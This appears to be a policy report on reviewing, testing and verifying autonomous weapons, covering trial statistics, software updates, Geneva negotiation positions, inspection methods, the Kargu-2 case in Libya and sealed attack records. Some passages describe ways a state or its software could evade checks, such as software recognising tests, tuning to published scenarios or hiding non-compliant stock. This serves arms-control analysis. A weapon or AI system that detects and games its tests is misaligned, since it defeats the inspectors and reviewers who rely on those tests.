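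Reviewers of a rifle can leave the choice of target to the soldier who will fire it, but the user of a radar-hunting munition only describes the target in advance. Its reviewers therefore need to know what it will strike in the conditions where the user is likely to launch it. Conditional approval is usually more useful than a plain yes or no. For example, reviewers might approve the munition only against certain types of radar, over the sea or uninhabited land, for up to thirty minutes, and in weather in which testers have tried it. Commanders would then treat these conditions as outer limits when setting the mission parameters, and would still have to judge each attack.

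*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes that reviewers examine each autonomous capability separately. A single weapon may autonomously navigate, avoid obstacles and identify targets, and an error in one function can cause errors in the others. If navigation drifts by 500 metres, for instance, a recognition system that works well over empty fields may end up operating over a busy road. Conn and colleagues propose that developers keep a file on each capability, covering its intended uses, programming methods, components and known risks, and the risks at every stage from design to deployment. The entry on testing covers whether the capability works and how it interacts with the rest of the system.

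Conn and colleagues use facial recognition as their worked example. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would rule it out as a trigger, but several of the test questions also apply to weapons aimed at objects, such as whether the system can recognise that a target is out of action, whether camouflage defeats it, and whether the test data are detailed enough to reveal its mistakes. Conn and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed data take more time and money.

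Their method of reviewing one capability at a time does not support their further claim that autonomous weapons are too varied to regulate as a class, since a treaty could still set general limits on time and targets. The method also requires a final test of the whole weapon. If a mission depends on five functions that each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all five will work only about 95% of the time.

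### Simulation, range trials and field trials

In a simulation, engineers feed the weapon's software recorded or computer-generated sensor data. They can run thousands of missions overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a munition approaching a crowded market. But a simulation contains only what its programmers put in. If they give every engine the same heat pattern, the test will never include the unusual tractor whose heat pattern looks like a tank's. Connecting the weapon's actual computer to simulated signals can also reveal hardware faults.

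In range trials, testers fire the real weapon on a closed site, often at old vehicles. These trials test the sensor and warhead properly, but each shot is expensive and testers soon run out of new terrain. They can gather far more data by carrying a munition with no live warhead under an aircraft and recording each moment when it would have attacked.

In a field trial, ordinary crews use the weapon in an exercise while an opposing force hides, jams and sets out decoys. These trials are the most likely to reveal mistakes like those of the Patriot crews in 2003, which involved people, displays and procedures as well as software. But an army can repeat these trials only a few times, so they provide little evidence about rare errors.

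Each method can expose faults in another. If a simulation predicts two false matches per 1,000 vehicles and a range trial finds twenty, the engineers have to correct the simulation before anyone relies on its other results.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives:

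n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If n trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The table also shows how many trials testers need if one failure occurs.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
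|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Below 1 in 4,000 | About 12,000 | About 19,000 |

The last row is the false-match rate that the weapon in the earlier example would need for 95% of its matches in the town to be tanks. No army would stage 12,000 live attacks to show that the weapon meets this rate, but testers could fly its sensor over roads and test it on that many civilian vehicles.

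A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still get through a series of 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. If its manufacturer ran five such series and showed reviewers only the best, there would be a 23% chance that the one they saw had no failures. Reviewers therefore need the results of every series, including abandoned ones. If engineers fix a fault, the weapon is a new version, and the count of trials should start again.

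Repeated passes over the same object may not count as separate trials. Suppose a munition passes 100 times over each of 30 lorries without a false match. If the software classifies a given lorry the same way every time, the test amounts to 30 trials, not the 3,000 its maker might report, and the result supports a false-match rate below 10%, not 0.1%. Testers also have to include real targets, because a weapon that never attacked anything would pass every test for false matches.

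Even if the true rate of wrongful engagement is 1 in 1,000, a weapon that examines 30 civilian vehicles per mission would wrongly engage three, on average, over 100 missions, unless a cap on engagements or a supervisor stopped some of these attacks.

### Why a result lapses when conditions change

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose testers examine 2,970 vehicles on dry summer roads and 30 in snow, with no false matches. The whole series supports a false-match rate below 0.1%, but the snow trials alone support only a rate below 10%, which is the figure a commander should use in winter. Tests in favourable conditions can be very misleading. The M85 bomblet had a failure rate of 1% on Norwegian gravel and about 10% in Lebanon.

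Testing a weapon in every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, and day and night make 40 combinations, and running 3,000 trials of each would take 120,000 trials. Testers can reduce this number if they know how the sensor works. A radio receiver hardly responds to whether the ground below is grass or sand, so testers of a radar-hunting munition can ignore that difference, but they cannot assume the same of a trained image classifier. Simple target profiles therefore need fewer trials, and they are also easier to understand.

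Deliberate deception by an enemy is harder to test for than the effects of weather. If one paint pattern in 10,000 makes the classifier mistake an object for a tank, 3,000 random trials have about a 74% chance of missing it, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every decoy. Random sampling cannot address this, so testing also needs people who try to fool the weapon. If they don't succeed, that shows only that they did not find a way, and no formula can convert that result into a failure rate for the weapon.

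States in Geneva argued mostly over which adjectives should describe the test environments. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The wording had changed by the final session. Australia wanted "realistic" back. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security warned in a joint statement that removing "variable" would tolerate tests in a narrow range of environments, and suggested "representative and anticipated". The United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might establish a weapon's performance. That is reasonable for a simple weapon with plenty of test-range data. The case for "variable" or "representative" is stronger, because without such a word a state could meet the requirement with the equivalent of the gravel test.

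### Turning a scenario into a test

Reviewers who want a weapon tested under representative conditions have to specify those conditions in writing. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published in June 2026 by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), could help. It describes situations on land, at sea and in the air in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons, both in wars between states and in conflicts involving armed groups. The scenarios follow a common template and deliberately omit some details. A user guide explains how to add a weapon's capabilities, vary the operational conditions and apply national doctrine. The compendium's stated purposes include examining technical requirements and supporting legal reviews, but it contains no legal conclusions. UNIDIR also used the scenarios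 in four workshops during the GGE's last session.

A scenario becomes a test when someone specifies its details and decides beforehand what would count as a failure. The table below is an invented example for a radar-hunting munition.

| Condition | Base case | Variations to test |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitters in the area | One enemy radar | An airport radar on a nearby frequency; a decoy |
| Link to the supervisor | Working | Jammed during the dive; jammed throughout |
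| Satellite navigation | Working | False signals |
| Radar's behaviour | Transmits continuously | Switches off during the dive |
| Surroundings | No buildings within 500 metres | Flats 150 metres away |

The tests might count as failures any attack on the airport radar, any strike outside the boundary, and any abort command that takes longer than five seconds to work. The first four rows give 36 combinations. Testers don't have to fly the munition past a block of flats, because its antenna cannot detect the flats and it would behave the same way without them. For the last row, lawyers have to decide whether that behaviour would be lawful so close to people's homes.

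Written scenarios would help countries that buy weapons but cannot build their own simulations, and Persi Paoli and colleagues mention states with limited modelling capabilities as likely beneficiaries. Scenarios could also sort out some disagreements between states. An earlier UNIDIR study found that many differences over how IHL applies to autonomous weapons come from older disagreements about the law itself. If two states reach opposite conclusions about the same scenario, they can at least find out whether they disagree about the law or about what the weapon would do.

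A manufacturer could tune its software to published test scenarios, so testers should keep some of the variations secret until the day of the test.

### Weapons that change their own settings

Test results apply only to the version tested. The December draft's clause against weapons significantly modifying their own mission parameters covers two kinds of change. A weapon might enlarge its search area or extend its time limit, which anyone could see by comparing its settings before and after. It might also learn during the mission, adjusting its recognition software in response to what it encounters. Its settings would still specify tanks, but the software would count different objects as tanks.

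Learning in the field is harder to defend. If 100 munitions each learn from their own sensor data, the army soon has 100 different, untested versions. A munition that treats everything it has struck as a confirmed target would also become more likely to hit a bus after hitting one by mistake. An enemy could train it by placing decoys in its path. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would cover such learning, and the testing problem is a good reason to ban it even where it might reduce the average error rate.

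A weapon can adjust to conditions without learning. For example, many radars raise their detection threshold in heavy rain by a fixed formula, which testers can check in rain. Türkiye's reading of the clause also allows autonomous navigation, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. A workable rule would allow adjustments that follow a fixed, tested formula within set bounds, and prohibit changes to the recognition software. The munition could still record sensor data. Engineers could use the recordings to train a new version at their base, test it and then release it to every unit.

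This gives up some military advantage. If the enemy starts using a new decoy, a weapon that learned in flight might adapt within a day, while the slower procedure could take weeks. But the commander would know which version was flying and what testers had found about it.

### When weekly updates need a new review

The December draft recommended that states review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By September the wording under discussion was "substantial", which worried Belgium and Mexico. The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it said legal reviewers know better. Ukraine opposed merging the clause on modifications with the duty to review new weapons, because the two apply at different stages of a weapon's life and the first guards against misuse.

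None of the adjectives comes with a way to measure the change. A change matters if it makes the weapon behave differently, and the amount of altered code is a bad measure of that. Changing one number, the score at which the software declares a match, could triple the rate of false matches, while a complete redesign of the maintenance menu might have no effect on targeting.

Engineers can check whether an update has changed which mistakes the software makes by running the old and new versions on the same recordings. For example, each version might mistake 10 of 10,000 civilian vehicles for targets. Little has changed if they are the same ten vehicles, but if they are different, the new version makes mistakes that no commander has been warned about. A review that looked only at the error rate would miss these because the rate is the same.

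Small changes also add up. If each of 50 updates raised the false-match rate by 2% of its previous value, no single update would look significant, but together they would raise a rate of 1% to 2.7%. Each update should therefore be compared with the last version that lawyers reviewed, not just with the previous update.

Full retesting is unrealistic with weekly software releases, because 3,000 new trials per release would add up to 156,000 a year. Replaying stored recordings takes far less work. But engineers who see the same recordings every week will gradually fit the software to them, so an independent team should withhold some from them and keep adding new ones.

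A sensible rule would sort changes into three levels. Changes to the target profile, the sensors, the training data, how the weapon enforces boundaries or how it responds to a lost link would always require a legal review. Other changes to software that affects targeting would require a comparison with the reviewed version, and a legal review if the results differed by more than a limit set in advance. Changes confined to a separate computer that cannot influence targeting would need only ordinary engineering checks, which would give designers a reason to keep the targeting software separate. Reviewers could approve some routine updates in advance, along with the test each must pass, as American regulators already do for certain medical devices that use AI.

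War would put pressure on any such rule, because a unit under attack will want a fix before the lawyers have finished. An armed force could release an urgent update early but, until the review is complete, allow crews to use it only over a smaller area or with a person approving each strike. These limits would make some weapons much less useful for a few weeks, which would encourage the force to employ enough reviewers.

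### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. In his memo, Hegseth described many of the office's functions as redundant and said he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

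Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone outside the services that develop weapons would judge whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. The services carry out most of the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programmes, analyses the results and reports to Congress. The cut therefore reduced independent scrutiny more than it reduced testing. With half the staff, the office has to oversee fewer programmes or give each one less attention, at a time when software is making the tests harder to interpret.

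Any resulting harm would be slow to appear and difficult to trace. A flaw that nobody tested for stays hidden until the weapon meets the conditions that expose it, and a later investigation might blame the crew. An outside evaluator is most useful for noticing what a programme's own testers left out. That work can look redundant to someone reviewing costs, although some duplication may well have existed.

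### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

An early version of the GGE's text would have had states ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. Negotiators dropped the sentence before December 2025. Human Rights Watch asked for its return, arguing that human control means little without these qualities. The July 2026 draft restored the four requirements, and delegations argued about them again in the final week.

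A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it does what they expect nearly every time. It is traceable if investigators can later reconstruct how it reached a result, and explainable if people can understand why it reached that result. A classifier that makes one false match per 1,000 vehicles may be very reliable even though nobody can predict which vehicle it will wrongly match or explain why.

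Several states objected that the terms are technical and have no settled legal meaning, so a state could not know when it had complied. The United Arab Emirates asked what standard of predictability and reliability the terms would require. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". The United Kingdom pointed out that "traceable" usually refers to tracking an AI system's data and decision logic, not tracing a strike back to an accountable person. It wanted to keep only explainability in the disputed sentence, since an earlier sentence already covered predictability and reliability.

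Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute argued that although IHL treaties do not name predictability as a separate requirement, nobody can take precautions or judge proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. They agreed with concerns that the three terms were vague, and proposed writing the substance of each into other paragraphs. They thought those paragraphs already covered most of it and that the main gap was traceability, for which they proposed a duty to keep operational logs.

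For three of the four terms, their solution is better than a list of adjectives. Explainability is harder to replace, because it matters most in conditions that testing didn't cover. Someone who knows that a munition reacts to a certain radio frequency can work out how it will behave near an airport where it was never tested, but cannot say much about how a classifier will behave in snow just from knowing that it passed 3,000 trials without snow. Explanations of a trained classifier can also be wrong, so they should add to test results and never replace them.

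The adopted report appears to set a weaker standard. Presenting it a few days later, In den Bosch, the chair, said that its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. He named none of the four terms, which suggests that they are no longer a separate standard, but his summary was short and one or two may remain in a subparagraph. Predictability probably remains in another form. Paragraph 32, which in July banned weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, is among those that Türkiye listed as using "must".

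"Understood" can also be read narrowly. A commander who has read that a weapon makes fewer than one false match per 1,000 vehicles on dry roads could claim to understand its effects without knowing what causes the errors. Whether that is enough depends on how closely the next mission resembles the test.

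## What inspectors and outside investigators can establish

Armed forces rarely release their test results and legal reviews, and the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems would not change this. The draft has no clause on inspections and gives no outside body a role. It relies on national legal reviews, voluntary exchanges and "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents.

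Even internal investigation met resistance at the GGE's final session. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, In den Bosch, limited the paragraph on investigations to a state's own use of the weapons. Russia still called it an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and asked to delete it. Pakistan did not see how the paragraph was intrusive, since it prescribed no forum, procedure or institution. Pakistan also argued that nobody can investigate a strike effectively unless the weapon's operation is traceable and explainable.

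The report that states adopted that week appears to add no outside verification. According to the United Nations record, In den Bosch said in his summary that it contains measures on responsibility and accountability, but he mentioned no inspections or body to carry them out. Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer referred to traceability, explainability, predictability, reliability, design or development. Without a duty of traceability, a state has less reason to keep the data needed to reconstruct a strike. Türkiye put on record its understanding that the report does not require states to share source code or training data. This is only one state's reading, but the text seems to give outsiders no right to either.

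Some rules on weapons work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, although none of these bans has compliance measures. But those weapons offer little military advantage, so a state loses little by obeying even if its enemy cheats. Limits on autonomous weapons can keep an army from attacking some targets, which makes cheating more tempting and each side more worried that the other will cheat.

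### Why a visit beforehand cannot rule out autonomy

Most of the work on verification concerns a ban on autonomous weapons that would still allow remotely controlled ones. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains why inspectors could not enforce such a ban by examining weapons before use. The same airframe, camera, computer and warhead can serve in either kind of weapon, and only the control software determines whether an attack needs a human command. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found nothing prohibited, they could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

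Gubrud and Altmann warned in 2013 that a weapon that already finds, tracks and prioritises targets, and waits only for a "go" signal, might be made fully autonomous by flipping a software switch. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even well-documented code is hard to interpret, and that an owner could deliberately obscure or encrypt it. Hardware is more informative for some systems than for others. A vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator was presumably built to act alone, but a vehicle with either one may also be able to do so.

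A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings. Altmann considers such a ban unachievable because around 40 countries already own armed drones. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he quotes, described arms control of AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable", but it also proposed looking for technical ways to verify future agreements.

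Gubrud and Altmann argued that a militarily useful autonomous weapon would probably need extensive testing, which is difficult to conceal on a large scale. A satellite image of a swarm practising on old tanks would be strong evidence of a breach if autonomous weapons were banned, but under a treaty that permits some of them, it might show a state carrying out the tests required by the treaty.

### What changes when autonomy is allowed

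If a treaty permits a radar-hunting munition within limits, inspectors have to find out whether its designers built in the limits and whether its users obeyed them. They do not have to prove that the munition cannot attack by itself. Confirming that a weapon has a certain feature is easier than confirming that it has no hidden one, and the owner has a reason to help. But a state could remove a software time limit after an inspection as easily as it could add an autonomous mode.

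Gubrud and Altmann proposed an exemption for defensive weapons that protect a place or vehicle with people in it and operate under human supervision. Where a person could react in time, the weapon would also have to hold fire for as long as safety allowed. They thought that narrow, clearly defined exceptions would not be particularly difficult to verify. That is convincing for the first condition, because an inspector can see that a gun is mounted on a crewed ship. But an inspector on deck cannot judge whether the gun holds fire for as long as it safely can, because that depends on software and timing.

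The table applies the same reasoning to the measures in the GGE's December draft, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Obligation | Evidence that could show compliance | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | Opened samples; tests on randomly chosen weapons | Whether weapons at other sites have the same device |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Number of warheads or missiles the weapon carries | How many weapons the user launches together |
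| Limit on duration | Fuel or battery capacity; a timed flight | Whether the user set a shorter limit for a given mission |
| Limit on types of target | Sensor type; the software's responses to inspectors' test data | Which target profile the user loads later |
| Limit on area | A trial flight at a boundary | The boundary set in combat, and navigation under jamming |
| Timely deactivation by a person | An abort during an exercise | Whether the link would work in war |
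| No significant change to mission parameters by the weapon | Comparison of software and settings before and after a flight | Changes stored where nobody looked |
| Testing, training and legal review | Test plans, course records and review conclusions | Failures that the state left out |
| Human assessment of legal obligations | Orders, planning records and interviews | Whether the person really considered the attack |

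Inspectors would also need a standard to apply. According to the United Nations transcript, Canada told the GGE that it did not regard the control measures as cumulative obligations. On that reading, inspectors who found a munition with no area limit could report the missing limit but could not call it a breach, because the owner might be relying on other measures. The draft also sets no maximum area or time, so inspectors could compare a weapon only with limits its owner had declared.

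### Batteries, sensors and fuzes

A physical inspection of a drone's battery can establish how long the drone can fly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small attack drone carries 300 watt-hours of energy and uses 600 watts in flight. It can stay up for 300 / 600 hours, or half an hour, regardless of its software. An inspector can confirm this by weighing the battery and reading its type, without seeing any code.

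The same measurement is a poor check on how large an area the drone searches. At 20 metres per second, the drone could travel 36 kilometres in half an hour, so it could strike anywhere in a circle of about 4,000 square kilometres. If its owner has promised to search no more than 5 square kilometres at a time, only the software enforces that limit. The owner could also fit a larger battery later. A sealed compartment with no spare room would make that harder, and investigators who recovered the drone could see the change.

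Sensors limit what a weapon can recognise. A munition with a radio receiver and no camera cannot pick out people by their shape, no matter how its owner rewrites the software. It might still home in on a person's phone, so inspectors would have to check which frequencies the receiver covers. Inspectors can learn much less from finding a camera, because the same camera can supply images to software that recognises tanks, trucks or people.

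Inspectors would rarely be able to open every weapon. If 5% of a stockpile lacked the required self-deactivation device, they would need to examine 59 randomly chosen munitions for a 95% chance of finding at least one without it. If opening a munition destroyed it, the state would lose all 59. The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose from the whole stockpile. They would find no violations if the state kept all its non-compliant weapons in an undeclared warehouse.

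Nuclear arms inspectors could often measure a physical quantity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions. Trained experts can check such a measurement against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent test that would reveal harmful behaviour before it happens, and methods for interpreting the inner workings of neural networks have not produced evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious obstacle to verifying what a trained classifier will attack, but it hardly affects the inspection of a battery or a fuze. That is a good reason to build as many limits as possible into hardware.

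### Confirming which software a weapon runs

Inspectors might be able to confirm which software a weapon runs without reading it. The technique, called remote attestation, uses security chips of a kind that many laptops and servers already contain. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The owner registers an approved version with the inspectors as a hash, a short code calculated from the software that changes if anyone alters a single bit.
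2. Each time the weapon starts, its security chip calculates the hash of the software that is about to run.
3. The inspector sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that never leaves it.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the registered one.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an earlier answer. The hash does not reveal the code, so the procedure would be compatible with Türkiye's position on source code.

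A matching hash proves that the software is the registered version, but somebody still has to establish that this version obeys the time limit. The hash must also cover the settings file, because otherwise the owner could change the limit from thirty minutes to twelve hours and the hash would still match.

Trust in the chip is a larger problem. A company that checks its own servers trusts the chip's manufacturer, but a rival state would suspect that the weapon's owner had copied the secret key or built a chip that always passes the check. Inspectors could supply the chips, but then the owner would suspect that they contained a hidden transmitter or a way to disable the weapon. The two sides could jointly buy a batch, pick some at random to take apart, and install the rest. That might work for a few hundred large weapons but would be very burdensome for thousands of cheap drones.

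The targeting software may not be on the weapon itself. Sari notes in EJIL: Talk! that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the component that identifies a target may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which components make up the autonomous weapon. An inspector could verify all of a missile's software and still miss the computer in another vehicle that selects its targets.

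Inspectors could also test behaviour directly by connecting the weapon's computer to simulated signals, entering a half-hour limit, and checking whether it stops attacking after thirty minutes. A device that reported only "pass" or "fail" would keep the weapon's other capabilities secret. But software can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only then, and regulators took years to discover it. Even if inspectors secretly varied the tests, a pass would not rule out a hidden mode.

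A more ambitious technique lets the owner prove mathematically that a particular AI model produced a particular output, without disclosing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which proving one run of Llama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, took 803 seconds on a single data-centre chip. At that speed, proving all 18,000 runs from a drone that examined ten images a second for half an hour would take about 167 days. The time needed could be much shorter, because investigators might need proof of only the one run that led to a strike, and a targeting classifier can be far smaller than Llama-13B. However, the proof would not establish that the image came from the weapon's camera, so a state whose weapon had hit a bus could run the registered model on a picture of a tank and present proof of that run instead.

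Recent work on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns large-scale development and deployment in data centres, which are big, stay in one place and use a lot of power. Some of the cryptography could carry over to the weapons covered in this report, but these may be small enough to fit in a rucksack, so their hardware would be much harder to count and locate.

### Evidence of human judgement

Outsiders can sometimes show that nobody exercised judgement. If the log shows that a commander activated 30 munitions over 30 different areas within five minutes, the commander had an average of ten seconds for each. Unless planners had assessed the areas beforehand, nobody can have considered the civilians in all of them. But a log that shows ten minutes for each area does not prove that the commander used the time to think about the attack.

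Signed forms are weak evidence of human control, because a state that expected inspections could produce complete paperwork whether or not its commanders exercised that control. Interviews are better, because an investigator can check what a commander knew about the munition and the area. A wrong answer suggests that the commander lacked that knowledge, though a correct one might only reflect preparation for the interview.

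Some states understand human judgement so broadly that investigators would have to look for evidence of it in many places. Israel told the GGE that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. An investigator would then have to question engineers and planners as well as the commander, possibly about decisions made ten years earlier. Each could say that someone else had made the important judgement.

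### Declarations, exercises and base visits

Altmann models routine checks on two European arrangements. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, and inspectors visited bases to count them. Altmann calls it defunct, and Russia withdrew in 2023. The Vienna Document of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe remains valid. Under it, participating states exchange military data, notify one another of large exercises and accept observers and inspections.

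For uncrewed weapons, Altmann proposes that states exchange photographs and dimensions of each type, and accept base inspections and observers at manoeuvres. He prefers that an international organisation, like the one for chemical weapons, carry out the visits. Photographs and dimensions help people recognise a weapon but show little about how it selects targets. For weapons that a treaty permits, states should also declare the sensor type, endurance, number of warheads, self-deactivation mechanism, and maximum search times and areas.

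Such a declaration would be useful even if inspectors never visited. If a state declared that a munition could fly for half an hour and investigators found a wreck with a two-hour battery, they would have good evidence that the declaration was false or that the state had modified the weapon. Without a declaration, the battery would show only that the munition could fly for two hours.

Observers at an exercise could watch an operator abort an attack, time the response and count how many weapons each person supervised. Because the host chooses the crew, the weather and the software, observers would learn more if they could pick the munition from a store and decide when to cut its link to the operator. The host might agree to this for an older weapon but refuse for a new one, because seeing how it reacts to jamming would help an enemy defeat it. In war, one sign to look for, Altmann suggests,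 is a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control.

For autonomous weapons, the threshold for inviting observers would also have to count weapons launched instead of troops. Under the Vienna Document, states must invite observers to exercises of at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017, and Western governments suspected that many more took part. An exercise in which twenty soldiers launched several hundred attack drones would fall far below that threshold.

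Base visits worked well for tanks because tanks are large and difficult to hide. Inspectors can count the loitering munitions in a declared store, but a garage could hold hundreds more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military factories as highly feasible within two to four years, though it lists political will and loss of privacy as large barriers. That rating is for inspections that look for particularly powerful new weapons, such as weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors at a drone factory could establish whether every drone leaves with a self-deactivation device, but not which version of the targeting software a brigade installs afterwards.

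A right to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drawing on a 2021 account, reports that nobody had carried one out. The right may have deterred some cheating, but routine visits would probably provide more information, because no member has to accuse another publicly to start one.

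Secrecy is the main political objection to verification. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the commentator Jin argues that international rules on military AI would be extremely difficult to verify because the secrets involved are so sensitive, and that each side fears the other will break its commitments. The secrecy argument is strongest for recognition software and responses to jamming, and weaker for a self-destruct fuze or a battery, since an enemy that has recovered a dud already knows about both.

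### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Investigators who arrive after an attack face much the same difficulty as inspectors who come before one. The best-known case involves the Kargu-2, a small warhead-carrying quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 against supply convoys and retreating soldiers in 2020. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

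The Panel did not identify a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or explain how it knew which mode the users had chosen. Many newspapers went further than the Panel and reported that a drone had hunted people on its own for the first time. STM's chief executive later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Three years after the Panel's report, Altmann said only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya.

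The Panel published photographs of a wrecked Kargu-2. Investigators can identify the model from a wreck, often the manufacturer, and sometimes the supplier through a serial number. That was valuable to the Panel, whose work included monitoring an arms embargo. But the drone could fly with or without an operator choosing the target, and its wreckage would look much the same either way.

A little probability theory makes the point exact. An investigator's odds that an attack was autonomous, after seeing some evidence E, are:

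odds after E = odds before E × P(E if autonomous) / P(E if a person chose the target)

A wreck is about equally likely to look the way it does whether the attack was autonomous or a person chose the target, so it does not change the odds. A recording of the radio spectrum would be more useful. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that the attack was autonomous, or odds of 1 to 4, and learns from a recording that the drone had no working link in its last 30 seconds. If that happens in 90% of autonomous attacks and in 30% of attacks on targets that a person chose before jamming cut the link, the odds triple to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. These figures are invented, but they show why even good outside evidence may not settle whether a person chose the target. The recording would also probably come from the side under attack, which has an interest in the result.

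Witnesses can describe what the drone did, such as circling for several minutes, passing over some vehicles and diving on another. They cannot see whether someone far away was watching through its camera. The circling does not settle this, because a drone might circle while an operator decides or while its software searches.

A drone that crashed without exploding is the most useful find for investigators, because its memory may hold the software version, the mission parameters and a record of the flight. The memory would have to survive the crash, and investigators would need to get past any encryption and rule out later tampering. Even then, finding software that can select targets would prove only that the drone had that capability. Ukraine's description of the Russian V2U drone likewise concerned what the drone could do, which is easier to establish than what it did in a particular strike.

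It is not known whether operators or the drones themselves chose the targets in Libya, and that fact could have decided whether a strike was acceptable under the rules now under discussion. If an operator watched a supply truck and chose to attack it, the ICRC's proposed limit to military objectives by nature would not apply, and existing IHL might allow the strike. If the drone chose the truck by itself, the strike would breach that limit. If it chose a retreating soldier, the strike would breach the proposed ban on targeting people. Investigators would find the same burnt truck and drone fragments whether the operator or the drone had chosen the truck.

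Even without knowing the drone's mode, outside investigators could establish who was hurt, which weapon hit them and probably which force launched it. That force is responsible for the strike whether or not a person selected the target. To find out how the drone selected it, investigators would need data that the force holds, so Gubrud and Altmann propose that states seal a record of every attack when it happens and open it to inspectors later.

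## Secure records checked after an attack

Gubrud and Altmann first described their sealed-records scheme in 2013, and Altmann updated it in 2024. Inspectors cannot rule out a hidden autonomous mode before an attack, so the scheme checks afterwards whether a person ordered it. The attacking state records the attack and keeps the recording. An international body receives only a short code, which it can later use to tell whether the state has altered the recording.

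The scheme was meant for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and permits remotely controlled ones. With some changes, it could also show whether a permitted autonomous weapon stayed within the limits its user had set.

### How the scheme works

The code is a cryptographic hash of the recording, like the hash that could identify a weapon's software. In the version that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, with Altmann's later additions, an attack would go through these steps:

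1. The state registers its remotely controlled weapons with a treaty organisation. It fits the weapons and their control consoles with "glass boxes", recorders whose hardware and software anyone may examine.
2. The operator and the commander unlock the weapon with physical keys that carry their identity codes.
3. The console stores what the operator saw, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, and every command, from just before the choice of target until shortly after the order to attack.
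4. The console's glass box calculates a hash of this recording and adds the time.
5. The console sends the hash and time to the weapon's glass box. That box also notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
6. The state keeps the recordings. The treaty organisation collects only the hashes and times, during inspections or over a secure channel.
7. Months later, the organisation asks for selected recordings, recalculates their hashes and compares them with the stored ones.

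If the hashes match, nobody has changed the recording since the attack. The command time recorded on the console must also be earlier than the time of the shot, or the operator's command could not have caused the shot. If the weapon's box contains the console's hash, the console and the weapon were in contact.

Comparing the times requires accurate clocks. If a command takes half a second to arrive and the two clocks differ by a second, a weapon that fired on its own just before the command could appear to have waited for it. The boxes would have to synchronise their clocks regularly.

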